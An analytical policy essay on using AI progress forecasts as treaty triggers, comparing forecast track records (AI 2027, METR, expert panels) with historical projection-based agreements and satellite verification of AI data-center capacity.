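OpenAI itself defined the intern, collected the data and declared the result. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI also published how often its AI succeeded at real internal tasks of different lengths, and updated the data in November. Google released similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam used both sets of data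 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to calculate that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an increase he made to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

A system could meet OpenAI's definition and still have a 16-minute horizon, because the intern gets well-defined tasks and human help, while Naam's figure covers whatever researchers ask for and requires the AI to succeed four times in five. If a treaty duty had been set to start when AI could do "research work lasting days", OpenAI's announcement would have triggered it in September, but under Naam's measure it would not have started yet. The companies' task data deserve some trust, since neither company gains much from publishing such low numbers.

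### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario describing month by month how AI might automate its own development and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its writers had no AI model to sell. One of them, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. When they began writing, its overall timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

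A detailed scenario is easy to check but almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contains 15 predictions, each with an independent 80 percent chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is about 3.5 percent. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues therefore measured how fast events were moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the pace at about 65 percent of the scenario's. At that pace, something the scenario placed twelve months ahead would take about eighteen.

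The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real bug reports, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached the predicted $500 billion about four months late.

The 65 percent also depends on the graders' choices. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The project averaged by category instead, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would have dominated the result. For the time horizon, it found a pace of 104 percent against one version of its forecast and 66 percent against its published chart, which contained an error. In July 2026, it revised the overall pace to closer to 75 percent.

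The scenario put the change from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At the original 65 percent of the predicted pace, it would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A modest shortfall in the first year had moved the forecast by up to two and a half years.

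The scenario's most important forecast for 2026 was that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. In the project's early grading, progress was behind that pace. On November 5, METR published a review of Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the review found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

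The match is inexact because the scenario compares research using AI with research without it, while METR compared two periods in which Anthropic used AI. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI sped up the work by a factor of about 1.7. It also warned that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine this because Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

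People still drew firm conclusions. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put the result several months ahead of the scenario. He noted that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which had criticized Amodei's forecast as too early, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Two weeks later, Naam's article found that the scenario overstated the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. He also cited two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain much of it.

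### What panels expected

Forecasters who don't build AI have often underestimated its progress. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and proven forecasters, asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that the median expert expected a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

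A reader pointed out that the test had 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but a gain of a few problems is a poor measure of how far off they were.

In spring 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records, to predict the longest time horizon at 80 percent success that any model would reach by the end of the year. Experts expected 3.4 hours and superforecasters expected 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. Five-sixths of the rise that experts expected had happened with more than seven months left in the year.

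A different group did better on tests. Epoch AI scored 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, who had answered a survey about 2025. These were their median forecasts for the end of that year:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
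| Cybench, cybersecurity challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue error is the largest in dollar terms, and the survey question explains only part of it. The question gave a baseline from August 2024 that was already out of date. Epoch AI estimated that even with the correct baseline of $6.4 billion, people who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only about $19 billion.

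AI progress on these tests was faster than experts forecast, but forecast dates for general AI have moved later. In July 2026, the median date for the "first general AI system" on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was October 2032, later than in early 2025. The institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AI outperforming the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century.

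### Interest or measurement

Companies that forecast practical effects too early stood to gain from seeming close to a breakthrough, while the panels whose forecasts of test results were too low did not. Self-interest would explain this pattern. Redwood Research pointed out that Amodei benefits both from fast AI progress and from having been right about it.

But AI 2027 was not promoting a comparable product, and its forecasts were also too early. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, and they had nothing to gain from doing so. Selection probably contributes too, because journalists remember a forecast of 90 percent in six months and forget the cautious ones.

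Self-interest also can't explain why measurements at a single company differ. In spring 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic said almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Researchers there estimated in March that they produced about 4 times as much as they would without AI. METR found that the models were improving 1.9 times as fast. The gain is smaller for researchers' output than for merged code, and smallest for model improvement.

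Arithmetic explains part of the decline. If an engineer spends 40 percent of her time writing code and AI instantly does 90 percent of that work, her job still takes 64 percent as long as before, so she works about 1.6 times as fast. At Anthropic, reviewing the extra code has become a bottleneck. Tests leave out most of this kind of work because testers choose problems with answers that a computer can check. Amodei told Patel that his remaining doubt concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars.

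Most of the pattern therefore seems to come from treating test scores and practical effects as the same thing. Revenue is the main exception, because it is a practical effect that forecasters greatly underestimated. A company's self-interest matters more after the deadline, when the company decides what its own forecast meant.

### A duty that starts on a forecast date

This evidence comes from a few dozen outcomes, nearly all from forecasts made a year or less ahead. The outcomes are also not independent, because one strong model can prove several forecasts wrong in a week. The longest record comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-range questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that subject experts and superforecasters had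 done about equally well overall. A negotiator therefore can't get a much more accurate date by asking one group instead of the other. The institute hopes to learn after 2030 whether people who are accurate over three years are also accurate over eight, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Suppose negotiators in spring 2026 had wanted inspections to begin when AI could complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert expected this in 2030, superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037. But AI could already complete 3.1-hour tasks at that success rate in May, and if that length doubled every four months, it would pass eight hours in late October 2026. Naam's comparison of test-based estimates with OpenAI's real tasks implies nearly nine hours this autumn. Inspections set to begin in January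 2030, based on the median expert's forecast, would then start more than three years late.

If the negotiators had meant the work that researchers actually give to AI, the starting point would be 16 minutes in October. Reaching eight hours from there would take almost five doublings. AI would get there in mid-2028 if each doubling took four months, and in the summer of 2029 if each took seven. It could take longer, because Naam thinks AI is improving more slowly on real tasks than on the tests. The expert date of 2030 would then be about right, although the experts were asked about METR's tests.

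So even if the clause set only a date, it would also need to name the tasks, the success rate and the judge, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the date was a good one. Anthropic similarly says that any agreed pause in AI development must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

If the forecast date decided when inspectors arrived, companies would also have a reason to forecast a date that is too late, so negotiators could not rely on companies' record of forecasting dates that are too early.

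## Earlier agreements that rested on projected or self-declared figures

No treaty depends on AI projections yet, so nobody knows how one would affect them. Other fields have more experience. During the Cold War, American officials projected how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. Later, oil exporters declared the reserves that might decide their production quotas, European governments handed out emission allowances based partly on projections, and countries earned climate credits measured against their own logging forecasts. The missile figures were estimates about a rival and belonged to no agreement, but the case shows how two hostile governments got from projections that were wrong by a factor of about forty to limits that each side could check.

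### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to project how many missiles would follow. Their joint estimate of February 1960 is available as the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, from the State Department's history office. Analysts later worked out how many launchers the Soviet Union had really had. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter compared the two sets of figures in a CIA history that Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprint:

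| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force estimate | Joint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The fear of a "missile gap" shaped American budgets and politics. After the Soviet successes of 1957, Washington started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. In January 1960 senators questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, for most of a day about why his figures were lower than earlier ones. The United States was ahead in missiles by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

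Soviet leaders encouraged American overestimates of their missile force. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, told them in 1961 that the claim was a bluff and that the missile force was practically nonexistent. Khrushchev could bluff because US intelligence agencies had little other evidence. In August 1960, they admitted that they could not positively identify a single operational launch site outside the test range, according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*.

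In that same estimate, U.S. Air Force intelligence thought a Soviet program of 700 launchers by mid-1963 most likely, while the director of central intelligence chose 400 and the Army and Navy chose 200. A large Soviet missile force strengthened the case for a bigger Air Force budget, and Bird and Bird find it unsurprising that the worst exaggerations came from the service likely to benefit. But self-interest explains the differences between the agencies better than it explains the error they shared. Even the Army and Navy projected more than twice the 91 launchers that existed in mid-1963, and the State Department, which had no missile budget to defend, leaned towards the high side.

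The Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and analysts shared the reasonable but mistaken assumption that because it could build the missile, it would deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was cumbersome, needed enormous support facilities and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders seem to have decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model.

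Most of the evidence against the Soviet missile estimates was the absence of expected activity. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August it had counted 15. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and there was no sign of them. An interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range. The Air Force replied that spy planes had not covered large parts of the country. The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that much of the evidence was negative, and that setting it aside as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

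Satellite photographs largely settled the argument over how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. The first fully successful satellite returned its film in August 1960 and supplied more usable photographs of the country than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. Analysts needed pictures of nearly every possible missile site to show that missiles were absent, and collecting them took another year. In June 1961 the US intelligence agencies' joint estimate for that summer was still 50 to 100 launchers. In September they cut it to between 10 and 25, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Air Force intelligence disagreed and estimated about 50.

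The September estimate also projected 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. Nineteen months earlier, the same agencies had projected 350 to 450 for that date. In 1961 they counted the launch complexes that seemed to be under construction, allowed for some they had missed, and estimated when the sites would be finished, expecting construction time to fall to about 18 months. They declined to give a figure for any date after mid-1963. Part of the improvement came from forecasting two years ahead instead of more than three, but most of it must have come from the photographs, because a projection made only 17 months ahead had put the 1961 total at 140 to 200 launchers, and there were four.

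According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, American estimates of Soviet forces in the 1960s were too low by about as many launchers as the 1950s estimates had been too high. The later error was far smaller as a share of the Soviet force, which had grown much larger. Analysts had failed to see how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to match or overtake the United States. Lowering the 1960s estimates to correct for the earlier overestimates would have made them less accurate.

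The first agreement limiting strategic nuclear weapons, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, required no projections. It froze the number of ICBM silos at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Each government checked the other with its own satellites, without inspectors on the ground, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). In Article V, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative reproduces, both promised not to interfere with the other's means of checking.

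The limits covered only what satellites could count, such as missile silos. Satellites could not count warheads, so both sides remained free to put several on each missile, and they did. The limit on silos held, but the number of warheads those silos could launch kept growing.

### OPEC's oil reserves

OPEC's members reported their own figures, whereas the American analysts had been guessing about another country's missiles. In March 1982, with demand for oil falling, the members agreed on a ceiling for their joint production and divided it into national quotas, but they could not agree on a method for setting the quotas. In 1986 they examined eight possible criteria, including reserves, production capacity, population and foreign debt, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge* (2003). If reserves counted, a country with more oil in the ground could expect a larger quota. Each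 government supplied its own reserve figure, and many regarded the details as a state secret.

During the 1980s the reported figures jumped. The Christian Science Monitor's *Does OPEC really have 80 percent of the world's oil* took these from American government data:

| Country | Before (billion barrels) | After (billion barrels) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 66.7 (1984) | 92.7 (1985) | 39% |
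| Iran | 48.8 (1987) | 92.9 (1988) | 90% |
| Iraq | 47.1 (1987) | 100 (1988) | 112% |
| Saudi Arabia | 172.6 (1989) | 257.6 (1990) | 49% |

Other compilers give different sizes and years for the increases. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* dates the Saudi increase to 1988, puts Iran's increase at 34 billion barrels instead of 44 billion, and includes an increase of 64 billion for the United Arab Emirates. Its total for the five countries between 1984 and 1988 is 237 billion barrels. The compilers agree that the increases were very large and sudden. The governments announced no discoveries to account for them, and Saudi Arabia gave no explanation, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute.

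Most writers attribute the increases in OPEC members' stated reserves to the quotas. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Better Understanding Urged For Rapidly Depleting Reserves* describes a chain reaction in which one member's revision raised its quota and the others retaliated with "huge unsubstantiated increases", and it cites an Iranian official, F. Barkeshli, as confirming this. It is doubtful that reserves were part of the rule that set the quotas, as some accounts claim. MEES, a Middle Eastern energy newsletter, reported in *New Study Focuses on Implicit Criteria for Quota Allocation* (1988) that OPEC's search for a "scientific" formula had failed because members disagreed about which factors should weigh most. They never agreed on a formula. If members inflated their figures, they did so for a rule that was only under discussion, and Kuwait revised its figure a year before the formal study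 of criteria began.

The rival explanation is that the old figures had been too low. Companies and governments usually publish "proved" reserves, a deliberately cautious measure. Under the strictest definition, there is a 90 percent chance that more oil than that remains. A country that had reported cautiously for years could therefore raise its figure sharply without lying. Kuwait's numbers don't fit either explanation well. In the series used by the Oil & Gas Journal's *Just how much oil does the Middle East really have*, Kuwait had pumped about 21.5 billion barrels by 1984 and reported 64 billion remaining. Together these make 85.5 billion, close to the 90 billion it announced in 1985. Kuwait may have switched to reporting all the oil it had ever found, including what it had already sold.

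The UK Energy Research Centre (2009) thought the quota negotiations were the more likely cause, but that correction may have played a part. Its best evidence is a comparison with an industry database that estimates proved and probable reserves together. This total should always be larger than proved reserves alone, but the official proved figures for several Middle Eastern members had come to exceed it. However, a footnote lists Saudi Arabia among the countries for which the database total is larger than the published figure, so the comparison is little evidence against the country with the largest increase. The Centre concluded that nobody could judge between the two explanations without third-party verification.

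In January 2019, while preparing to sell shares in its state oil company, the Saudi government announced that the American consultants DeGolyer and MacNaughton had estimated the company's reserves at about 263 billion barrels, slightly above its own figure. This supports the view that the old numbers were too low. But the consultants worked for the company and used its data, and their estimate was for 2017, not 1990.

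OPEC itself gave up on reserves as a criterion. In 1993 its members adjusted the quotas towards their current production capacity, which outside agencies survey and which a country can demonstrate by pumping. The Oil & Gas Journal judged in 2003 that manipulation had made reserve figures useless for any quota system. It added that bad reserve figures were not OPEC's main problem, since OPEC could not enforce its quotas and members generally produced more than the ceiling allowed. Members were still tempted to inflate their reserves after the 1980s. The Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's reserves reflect politics* reported that Iraq raised its reserves from 115 to 143 billion barrels in 2010, when it was expected to rejoin the quota system, and that Iran raised its own from 138 to 150 billion within days.

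### The EU carbon market, 2005 to 2007

The European Union had an advantage over OPEC because its law required companies to have their emissions verified. But governments handed out the allowances before the first verified figures were available.

The EU's emissions trading system started in January 2005. Power stations and factories needed one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, and could trade allowances. For the first phase, which ran to the end of 2007, each government wrote a national plan setting how many allowances its plants would get, nearly all of them free. The European Commission reviewed the plans and reduced the allocations in some. Few governments had reliable records for individual plants, so they used data that companies volunteered and then projected growth up to 2007. A company that reported high past emissions or high expected growth could hope for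 more free allowances, and a government that accepted its claims protected its own industry.

Traders had only these projections, and the price of an allowance climbed to about 30 euros in April 2006. At the end of that month, a few countries' verified emissions for 2005 became public and were well below the number of allowances. The price fell by about half within days. In May the Commission published figures for most of the EU, which confirmed a surplus. Companies couldn't carry first-phase allowances into 2008, so by the end of 2007 an allowance was worth a few cents.

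Most commentators concluded that governments had given out too many allowances. The economists Denny Ellerman and Barbara Buchner pointed out in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (2008) that the surplus alone could not show this. Suppose a power company receives 100 allowances and emits 95 tonnes. The figures would be the same whether the company had inflated its projection of 100 tonnes or would have emitted 100 tonnes but burned less coal because each tonne it saved was worth 20 euros.

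To answer this question, Ellerman and Buchner first looked at how the surplus was spread. Honest errors should leave some plants with too many allowances and others with too few, while a country or industry in which almost every plant has a surplus has probably received too many. Some countries, especially in eastern Europe, showed this second pattern, but British plants were short of allowances overall. Ellerman and Buchner then estimated what emissions would have been without the market, using earlier emissions, economic growth and the usual yearly improvement in efficiency. By this estimate, companies had cut emissions by between 50 and 100 million tonnes a year.

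Over the first two years, emissions were about 3 percent below the allowances, or some 60 million tonnes a year, so the cuts could account for all or most of the surplus. Governments had still been generous, because modest cuts were enough to leave a surplus. The weakest part of the estimate is its starting level, which depends partly on the emissions that companies reported when they were asking for allowances. If they exaggerated, some of the apparent cuts never happened. Ellerman and Buchner gave such a wide range partly for this reason.

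For the second phase, from 2008, the Commission judged national plans against verified emissions for 2005, adjusted for expected growth and efficiency, and cut the proposed totals by about a tenth. Poland and Estonia sued, and in 2009 an EU court annulled the decisions on their plans, ruling that the Commission could not replace a government's method and figures with its own. From 2013 the EU replaced the national plans with a single limit that falls by a fixed amount each year.

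The verified starting point was accurate, but the growth projected from it was not. A recession began in 2008, emissions fell, and by 2013 companies had accumulated about two billion spare allowances. No government had misstated anything, and the Commission had solved the problem of padded data, but it still had to guess how the economy would grow.

### Forest reference levels

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, let countries use projections as baselines for their forests in its second period, from 2013 to 2020. Forests absorb carbon dioxide as they grow and lose stored carbon when people cut them down. Countries with targets had to count changes in their managed forests, and in 2011 they agreed to measure them against a "reference level". A few chose their 1990 level, but most used a projection of what their forests would absorb and emit under existing policies, including the effect of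 expected timber harvests.

Countries had a respectable reason to use projected baselines for their forests, since a 1990 baseline would have penalized them for the age of their trees. Much of Europe's forest was planted within a few decades and was aging together, so it would absorb less carbon and be due for felling whatever governments did.

But the country making the projection also partly decides how much to log. Suppose a country's forests absorb 50 million tonnes a year. It projects that more logging will reduce this to 40 million, and the other countries accept 40 million as its reference level. If it then logs a little less than projected and its forests absorb 48 million, it earns credit for 8 million tonnes, even though its forests absorb less than before. Environmental groups called this a logging loophole. A country that planned to burn more wood for energy could include the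 extra felling in its reference level, and because the accounting rules treated wood burned in power stations as carbon-free, those emissions would not be counted anywhere.

Negotiators built in some safeguards. Projections could include only policies that countries had adopted by the end of 2009, and credits from forest management could not exceed 3.5 percent of a country's base-year emissions. In 2011, before the levels took effect, teams of international experts reviewed the data, models and assumed harvests in each submission. They asked for explanations and recommended changes, and some countries revised their figures. The experts could establish whether a country had calculated its projection consistently from its stated assumptions, but not whether it really intended to cut that much timber, and they had no power to impose another number. Countries that later changed their methods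 had to recalculate their levels to keep them comparable with reported emissions.

In the years that followed, the EU's forests absorbed more carbon than their reference levels. As with the carbon market, this could mean that governments had managed their forests better than planned, or that they had projected more logging than would have happened anyway.

Giacomo Grassi and colleagues, in *Science-based approach for credible accounting of mitigation in managed forests* (2018), proposed keeping the allowance for ageing trees but excluding plans for more logging. A country would project its forests forward as if it continued to manage them exactly as its records showed it had in the recent past. Projected harvests could still rise as older trees reached the age at which foresters already cut them. In 2018 the EU adopted this rule for its members for the years from 2021, with 2000 to 2009 as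 the documented period. In 2023 it decided that from 2026 it would measure countries against the removals they had reported for 2016 to 2018, without using a projection.

### What the cases have in common

| | Missile gap | OPEC reserves | EU carbon market | Forest reference levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the figure | US intelligence agencies, about a rival | Each member, about itself | Companies and governments | Each country, about itself |
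| What depended on it | US weapons budgets | Possible production quotas | Free allowances | Climate credits |
| What happened to it | Up to 50 times too high, then too low in the 1960s | Rose 39–112% in a year in four countries | About 3% above emissions | Below what EU forests absorbed |
| How others checked it | Satellites and a spy | No independent check | Verified emissions, after 16 months | Expert review of methods |
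| What replaced it | Limits on existing silos | Quotas closer to production capacity | Verified emissions, later one EU limit | Documented past practice, later reported removals |

In each case, someone who supplied the figure stood to gain from the direction of its error, which is consistent with the model of biased speakers described earlier. But none of the errors proved that anyone had lied. The Army and Navy also overestimated Soviet missiles, though they had less to gain than the Air Force. Kuwait may have changed its definition, and real cuts may explain most of the European surplus. Measurements established the size of the missile and emissions errors but not the motives behind them. People still disagree about OPEC's numbers because no outsider could measure them.

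After the error came to light, the people writing the rules replaced projections with things that already existed. They froze the number of silos, surveyed pumping capacity, and started from verified emissions or recorded forestry. Not every replacement worked. Countries put more warheads in a fixed number of silos, and a recession made a limit ineffective even though it was based on good data. But these failures came from what the rules left out or their writers could not foresee, and no party could cause them by overstating its figures.

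An agreement in force also makes it harder to tell whether the original projection was right. The Soviet projections were easy to check because no limit was changing what the Soviet Union built. In the carbon market and the forests, the rules gave people a reason to act differently, so the projected future without those rules never happened.

The four cases also show that timing matters. Kuwait raised its declared reserves before OPEC had begun its formal study of quota criteria. No treaty allowance depends on today's AI figures, so the spending guidance that proved too low in 2025 is poor evidence of what the same companies would report if their country's allowance depended on it. A baseline is useful only if someone records it before negotiators name the unit for setting allowances.

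Outsiders can already see much more of AI development than American analysts could see of Soviet missile forces in 1959. Private trackers watch data centers by satellite, so nobody could now invent a few hundred large sites. But chips, unlike missile silos, can be moved, and smugglers have already taken many into China, so a count of buildings would miss some of them.

The largest difference between these cases and AI is how quickly the measured quantity changes. Emissions barely changed in the 16 months the EU waited for its first verified figures, and its forest rule could rely on records more than ten years old. If the computing capacity of the largest AI data center keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow nearly fivefold in 16 months. If negotiators replaced projections with a verified figure from the recent past, as the EU did, an AI limit could be far below the capacity the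 parties were already running by the time inspectors had confirmed that figure.

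## Checking computing capacity, and seeing what comes next

Parties to an AI agreement could get their first figures sooner than the EU did. Outsiders can quickly estimate a large data center's capacity because its cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Their estimates are rougher than an inspector's count would be, and errors enter at several steps.

### From cooling fans to chips

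Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment at a site limits how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organization's analysts use this fact. They usually learn of a site from the news, a company announcement or another database, then look for it in satellite images. Three features distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation.

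The analysts count and measure the cooling units, then estimate how much heat each can remove, using a model that Epoch built from the specifications of hundreds of products. The units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting, so the analysts divide the total by an overhead factor to get IT power. To get facility power, they multiply IT power by 1.2 at the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 elsewhere, unless they have evidence for another figure.

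A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, for which the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Cooling capacity is only an upper limit on the power the computers use. Epoch AI lists the first building on that campus at 79 megawatts of IT power. If the building with seven towers is the same size, its cooling could serve more than twice as many computers as it holds. Google may have installed spare towers, or the towers may also serve other buildings.

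The model's estimate of how much heat a cooling unit removes could in theory be off by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the owner runs the unit, but Epoch has found smaller errors in practice. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity. Elsewhere they fell between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value, such as the power implied by a known number of chips. However, Epoch adjusted the model to fit these reference values, so its errors at new sites could be larger. Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

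Abilene, the main Stargate site, has unusually good evidence. Epoch had six sources for its power capacity, and Crusoe, the developer, disclosed the number of chips. The estimate for one of the eight buildings goes like this:

| Step | Result | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power, from six sources | 147 MW | The sources range from 139 to 190 MW |
| IT power, dividing by 1.4 | 105 MW | 122 MW if the right factor were 1.2 |
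| Number of chips, at 2.1 kW each | About 50,000 | 65,000 if facility power were 190 MW |
| H100-equivalents, at 2.5 per chip | About 125,000 | About 81,000 if the building held H100s |

The 2.1 kilowatts come from Nvidia's rating of up to 1.2 kilowatts for the Blackwell chips used there, multiplied by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server and the network. The result matches the 50,000 chips per building that Crusoe disclosed. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch worked backwards from the chips to get some of its six power estimates.

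For most sites, nobody has disclosed which chips are used, so Epoch consults its records of which company bought which chips and assumes they go into use about three months after the sale. The last two steps therefore depend on sales data, not images.

Some other evidence comes from the companies themselves. Permit applications give the number of generators a developer plans to install, but developers write the applications and may change their plans. Elon Musk's posts on X have helped Epoch estimate the size of xAI's data centers. By the definition used here, a company's own statement can't verify its declaration, but it can expose a mistake in an outsider's estimate, as happened at Abilene.

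### Whether the computers are running

On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI published its survey of the Stargate sites and estimated that 0.6 gigawatts were operating at Abilene, equivalent to four buildings at 147 megawatts each. A later post by Oracle implied that only 200 megawatts were running on April 22. Epoch AI converted that figure to about 0.3 gigawatts for the whole facility and halved its estimate on April 23.

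A finished building can look the same from above whether or not it is running. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to install and connect the equipment. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence that both are in place. Such a database can therefore list capacity as operating because a building looks ready.

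Oracle's post was fairly credible because a company that sells computing has little to gain by making a flagship site look half as busy. But the correction came from one of the companies Epoch was checking, and a company that wanted to hide a delay could have said nothing.

Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach 0.6 gigawatts in late May, so a dating error of about five weeks had doubled the estimate of capacity. Parties to an agreement could get similarly different figures without anyone misstating anything, if one counted on the first of the month and another on the last. They would need to agree on a counting date, and on whether a building counts when it first draws power or when its computers start work. Epoch notes that companies already use "operational" in both senses.

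### What announcements said and what images showed

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared public claims with satellite images at two sites. Its author had worked on Epoch's database, so the study isn't an independent test of Epoch's method.

One site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center. An image from the day before showed disturbed soil and the outline of the site, so the announcement was accurate. Khazna also said the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025.

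On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 showed that the builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna's April update also said that the initial phase would be finished in December 2026. The company was overstating its progress while adopting a more realistic completion date.

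Epoch's 150-day rule gives a rough check on these dates. The roof was well advanced on November 13, 2025. Even if the builders had finished it that day, the site would have started operating in April 2026 at the earliest. Anyone with the images could have rejected the original date, but the images couldn't show whether Khazna would meet the new one.

The other site is Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. FAS identified three substations there. The local utility had published capacities of 8 and 150 megawatts for two of them. The third was about as large as the 150-megawatt one, so FAS inferred that it had the same capacity. This fit the utility's statements that it was supplying 150 megawatts and that xAI had asked for 150 more. Epoch's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts. That range includes the correct total of 300, but it is too wide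 to show whether a site complies with a limit of, say, 350.

Images were more useful for checking gas turbines. According to FAS, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, and aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. In July it got approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Turbines stand outdoors, so anyone with a photograph could count them and compare the total with the number permitted, much as American and Soviet analysts could count each other's missile silos.

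Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to FAS's summary of their argument, it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. FAS replies that images can't show chips but can independently confirm construction progress and support broad estimates of capacity.

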